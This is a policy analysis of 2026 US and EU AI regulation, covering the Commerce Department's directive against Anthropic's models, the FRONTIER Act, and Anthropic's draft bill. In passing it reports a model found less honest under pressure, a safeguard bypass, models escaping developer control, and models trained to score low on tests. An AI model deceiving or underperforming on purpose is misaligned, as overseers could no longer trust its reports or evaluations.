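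Unlike drug developers, AI labs can launch most models without permission, so they can choose when to release them. They also work on a much shorter cycle. A drug company that cancels a trial this year may have one fewer medicine in the 2030s, while a lab that cancels a training run could have a gap in its releases within a year. Outsiders can count the drug trials that never start because companies register most of their trials publicly, but there is no equivalent register for training runs.

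## Is the cause the change of policy or case-by-case discretion?

The June directive to Anthropic reversed stated policy, but it was also strict, came without notice, rested on unpublished criteria and applied to a single company. Any of these features could have made labs more secretive, more inclined to lobby or slower to release models, and each calls for a different remedy. If the policy change is the cause, officials should keep their promises. But if the cause is officials' freedom to decide case by case, labs would face much the same incentives under a policy that never changed.

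The two American reversals of 2025, which ended Biden's AI order and the diffusion rule, caused labs little trouble. Abruptness alone doesn't seem to worry companies, although both reversals loosened the rules, which companies usually welcome.

### The two June cases compared

In June 2026 officials restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI within two weeks of each other, by different means.

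| Feature | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding order | Request |
| Timing | Three days after launch | Before launch |
| Warning | Ninety minutes to comply | About a month of previews and talks |
| Access that remained | None for two weeks, then selected US organisations for Mythos 5 only | About 20 customers |
| Reason | A reported bypass of safeguards | The model's general level of ability |
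| Published conditions for ending it | None | None |
| Length | 18 days | 13 days |
| Earlier relations with the administration | A lawsuit against the Pentagon | Mostly friendly |

The OpenAI case was also less of a reversal. Trump's order of 2 June had described a voluntary stage in which selected partners would get a model early, and officials asked OpenAI for something close to that before they had written the rules for it. The directive to Anthropic was much harder to reconcile with the order.

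Afterwards, both companies objected in public and kept publishing awkward safety findings. They differed most clearly in their lobbying. Anthropic's lobbyists began contacting the Commerce Department and the Treasury as well, while the subjects OpenAI lobbied on hardly changed. Both companies faced unpublished criteria, so those can't explain the difference. The binding order and the loss of a product already on sale could, but so could Anthropic's older quarrel with the Pentagon.

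The cases differ in at least five ways that might matter: legal force, timing, warning, remaining access and relations with the administration. Even if each had a fixed effect and nothing else mattered, measuring them all would take at least six cases. Two cases can show that officials are willing to use both methods and that a request can hold up a model for almost as long as an order, but not how OpenAI would have reacted to an order.

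Officials' silence contributed to the suspicion that they had singled Anthropic out. Just Security argued that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by publishing guidance on the threat, what Anthropic had to do about it, and whether other models might face the same treatment. Such guidance would have helped Anthropic's competitors as much as Anthropic.

A lab that has been spared also can't count on being spared again. Chatham House notes that a national security directive on 5 June required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. The Pentagon had made much the same demand of Anthropic months earlier.

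### What a reversal adds

Suppose the government announced overnight that every model above a published threshold must spend 30 days in review. A lab that had planned to launch the next morning would lose a month. The reversal would disrupt its plans only once, because it could schedule later launches around the review. From then on, it also could not shorten the wait by hiding a test result or calling a cabinet secretary.

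If officials had reviewed models case by case since 2023, without criteria and without ever changing their approach, each launch would still give the lab a reason to court officials and to worry about how they might read its system card. This suggests that discretion has a more lasting effect on secrecy and lobbying than a reversal does.

Reversals still matter, because they make labs doubt any rule the government later writes down. In the earlier disclosure example, publishing a result was worth 17 to a lab, counting both the benefit of publication and the avoided risk of being caught hiding the result. Suppose officials now publish criteria under which the result is harmless. If they ignored those criteria, publishing would raise the chance of an intervention by 25 percentage points, and the lab would lose 200 if one happened. A lab that thinks there is a 10% chance of officials ignoring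 the criteria expects to lose 5 by publishing, which is less than 17, so it publishes, but at a 50% chance the expected loss is 25 and it keeps quiet.

Many companies had reason to become more doubtful in June, because the directive was hard to reconcile with the Commerce Department's advice on remote access and Trump's disclaimer about licensing. Publishing criteria now would therefore probably help less than it would have in May.

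### Duties written into law

California, New York and the European Union have set duties for frontier labs by law. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Much the same companies | Makers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above about 10²⁵ operations |
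| What labs publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same | A summary of the training data |
| What labs report to officials | Serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger; summaries of risks from internal use | Serious incidents within 72 hours | Technical documents on request; serious incidents "without undue delay" |
| Trade secrets | Labs may redact them | Labs may redact them | Officials must keep them confidential |
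| Express power to withdraw a model | No | No | Yes |

A lab that redacts a document under SB 53 must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted version for five years. California also exempts incident reports from its public records law. These protections keep information from competitors and journalists but, unlike aviation's reporting scheme for pilots, don't promise lenient treatment to a lab that reports a problem.

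SB 53 complicates the evidence on disclosure because, since January, it has required large labs to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Some of what Anthropic and OpenAI put in their cards after June was therefore compulsory. But the law doesn't obviously require some of what they disclosed, such as Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure.

The EU has the strongest powers of the three. Its officials can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which is roughly what the Commerce Department did to Fable 5. But the statute defines when they may do this and guarantees the company a hearing.

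A company can still be unsure what a statute requires if its terms are vague. GovAI's comparison of launches in the EU and Britain suggested that unpredictable officials can cause delays even under a published law.

The EU has also reversed itself, through legislation. The AI Act's duties for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. In July 2025 a spokesman for the European Commission ruled out any pause. That November the Commission proposed a delay, and legislators moved the date to December 2027 for most of these uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The main duties for frontier models did not change.

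Companies had more than eight months' notice of this reversal and could argue about it in public. It applied to everyone and took nothing off the market. It rewarded waiting, because a company that had put off its preparations lost less than one that had started early. But it gave nobody a new reason to hide a test result, and a lab could not have obtained a private exemption through a personal relationship with a commissioner.

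### The FRONTIER Act

The main AI safety bill in the US Congress is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes duties that grow with a developer's size. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on it. Larger developers would also have to publish a safety framework, undergo yearly audits and report catastrophic risks from internal use. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would have to hire a government-licensed organisation to assess whether their precautions were adequate.

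Labs could redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. According to PolicyRisk, the bill would also exempt assessment reports from freedom-of-information requests, while the regulator would still get unredacted copies.

The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The secretary would have to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The secretary would also have to give reasons for each order and state the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

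Under these rules, the department would have had trouble suspending Fable 5 over a bypass that may have been minor. If it had met the standard, the suspension could still have lasted just as long, because a provisional order can last up to 45 days, but Anthropic would have received a written explanation and a list of conditions. Export law offers a company much less, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts the department from the usual public notice and most ordinary court review. A company that sues has to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

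The bill may leave a gap. Its emergency power would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model "on imminent-catastrophic-risk grounds", but the department could perhaps send another export control letter citing concern about foreign military users instead. The June order's promise about licensing left a similar gap.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Dario Amodei's essay of 10 June called for mandatory testing and a legal power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's accompanying proposal would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

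Four months later, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a much narrower power. To suspend a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

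The draft would protect a lab from a repeat of 12 June better than the FRONTIER Act would, but safety advocates thought it protected labs too well. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the editor of Transformer pointed out that the court would not have to defer to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer and users. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the department could never set standards for them.

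Hashim read the draft as the work of a company "targeted by a capricious executive branch" and now trying to protect itself. If he is right, the directive changed what Anthropic asked Congress for and made the company, one of the main supporters of strong government powers, more wary of those powers. That would be an important effect that lobbying totals don't capture.

Anthropic gives a different account. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, called the draft a translation of the June proposal into legislative language. Cimino said the company had shared it with a few congressional offices and had left out some things it wanted. Anthropic had already asked for a transparent process set out in statute in its statement on the night of the directive, so its interest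 in legal limits predates October. Earlier drafts would show whether the court requirement came before or after 12 June.

Anthropic has told lawmakers that it will rewrite the part of the bill that overrides state laws, which Cimino called "not precise enough". There is no public sign that anyone has introduced the bill.

### Other positions

*白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an August report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes the other companies' positions. OpenAI wants one national standard in place of differing state laws. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, proposed that states such as California, New York and Illinois first pass similar laws, which Congress could then adopt for the whole country. Google's Kent Walker suggested that an independent body, supported by the industry and supervised by the federal government, verify voluntary safety audits. Meta, Microsoft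 and Nvidia oppose early restrictions on models themselves and defend open weights.

At that time Anthropic opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed a law at least as strong. That position helps explain the anger at its October draft, which would have overridden several state laws in return for federal rules that critics considered weak.

The White House prefers its voluntary framework. 高 reports that at a meeting with the companies on 4 August, Trump's advisers said they would not test open-weight models for the time being. The five Democratic senators who complained about the administration's unpredictability asked it for the criteria it uses to judge models and the basis of the controls on Anthropic. They wanted Congress to pass public rules to replace the White House's changing instructions.

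### What each remedy would change

Published thresholds would mostly affect secrecy and lobbying. A lab could disclose a result well below the threshold without much fear. A result just above it would become more dangerous to disclose, so the lab would have a stronger reason to hide the result or repeat the measurement until it came out lower. Friendly officials could also do less for a lab. Thresholds would help small developers most, since the largest labs have already seen the framework.

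Notice and a right of appeal would reduce the losses that interventions cause. In the disclosure example, a lab kept quiet when publishing raised its chance of losing 100 by 0.25. If a chance to fix the problem cut the loss to 60, the expected loss from publishing would fall from 25 to 15. That is below the threshold of 17, so the lab would publish.

Advance notice would also reduce the incentive to launch late. In the earlier release example, a lab that launched at once and then faced an intervention was left with 40. If notice let it keep enough customers to raise that to 60, and the delay cost stayed at 10, the lab would wait only when the chance of intervention was above 50%, up from 25%.

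Protecting labs that report problems would make disclosure less risky for them. The protection would have to cover penalties as well as trade secrets. It would also need limits, because otherwise a lab might launch a model it knew to be unsafe and then report the consequences to escape punishment. Federal leniency would not stop lawsuits by customers or by states such as California.

Equal treatment would weaken the race for access, because a lab gains less from a friendly official if its competitors get the same terms. But it would do little to make labs more candid or careful if decisions stayed unpredictable, as they would if a government restricted every lab's models at random. What counts as equal treatment is also unclear. The White House framework leaves out open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release, but those models also trail the best closed ones by some months.

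Of these remedies, notice and appeal seem most useful on their own because they help even when labs and officials disagree about how dangerous a model is. The usefulness of published thresholds depends more on whether labs trust officials to follow them.

### The case for discretion

Congress has been slow to pass AI laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that committees had approved 11 AI bills between the start of the summer and mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. In June, Amodei described even the government's early steps as "at least a year out of step" with AI's progress. If Fable 5 had been as dangerous as officials feared, they could not have waited for a law. Just Security criticised the directive's secrecy but accepted that, without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department might have no other tool.

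Labs can also game fixed thresholds. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so a model trained with slightly under 10²⁶ operations next year may be more dangerous than one above the threshold today. The FRONTIER Act would close one loophole by counting later modifications towards the total. But officials could only raise the thresholds, not lower them to catch small, dangerous models. An official with discretion can judge a model by what it does, regardless of how its developer trained it.

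Some criteria may have to stay secret. The government's benchmark measures how well models attack computer systems, and a detailed description could show foreign hackers which weaknesses worry American defenders. Labs could also train their models to score low on a published test. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that, because of this secrecy, developers may not know in advance whether a model is covered, and outsiders can't comment on the criteria as they could on an ordinary standard.

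These are good reasons for keeping test questions secret and for having a fast emergency power, but weaker reasons for keeping the whole procedure secret. Officials could publish who decides, how long a review may take, and how a lab can appeal, without revealing anything about the tests. They could give the detailed reasons to staff with security clearances, and judges already examine classified evidence in private. 高 reported that in August no single department or official was in charge of dealing with labs on AI regulation, which national security can hardly require.

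Discretion did help Anthropic in one respect, because the department could let some organisations use Mythos 5 again after two weeks by sending a second letter, whereas a contested court case might have taken longer. But this is a weak argument against formal rules. Frazier and Rozenshtein argued that the alternative to well-considered regulation now was "indiscriminate and panicked" regulation later.

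### Would a law last?

The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first, which is very unlikely. In September Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, would not commit to a vote and said it might not come until next year (Mark, 2026, *No AI regulation until next year*). Faisal (2026), in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, goes further and reports that Guthrie said the bill would no longer advance. Republican and Democratic negotiators in the Senate disagreed about how far a safety law should go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*).

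Obernolte and Trahan have since released a revised outline. Faisal reports that it would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department and allow corrective orders when a developer leaves serious risks unaddressed. They will have to introduce a new bill in January, when Democrats take control of both houses and Frank Pallone is expected to replace Guthrie as chair. The new leaders favour stronger oversight, so a lab that planned around the July text could face stricter final duties.

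Trump would still have to sign the bill, or two-thirds of each house would have to override his veto. He has resisted broad regulation, but his supporters are divided. Frazier and Rozenshtein note that Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in Trump's movement urged him in May to require testing of advanced models.

The obstacles that make a law hard to pass would also make it hard to repeal. A president can withdraw an executive order in a day, but repealing a statute takes both houses and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. With Democrats controlling Congress and a Republican in the White House, neither party could easily undo a law that both had accepted. Companies would also have advance notice of any attempt, as they did in Europe.

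Much of the law's effect would still depend on officials. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would give a new under secretary 180 days to write minimum safety requirements and the rules for licensing evaluators. During that time, a lab would have the same reason to wait as in July 2026, when the White House framework was nearly due. Later officials could rewrite these rules after public notice, or enforce them more strictly against some labs than others. The Commerce Secretary, a political appointee, would decide when a risk was imminent. But the secretary would have to give the lab written reasons and defend them to a judge, which Howard Lutnick did not have to do before Anthropic switched off Fable 5.
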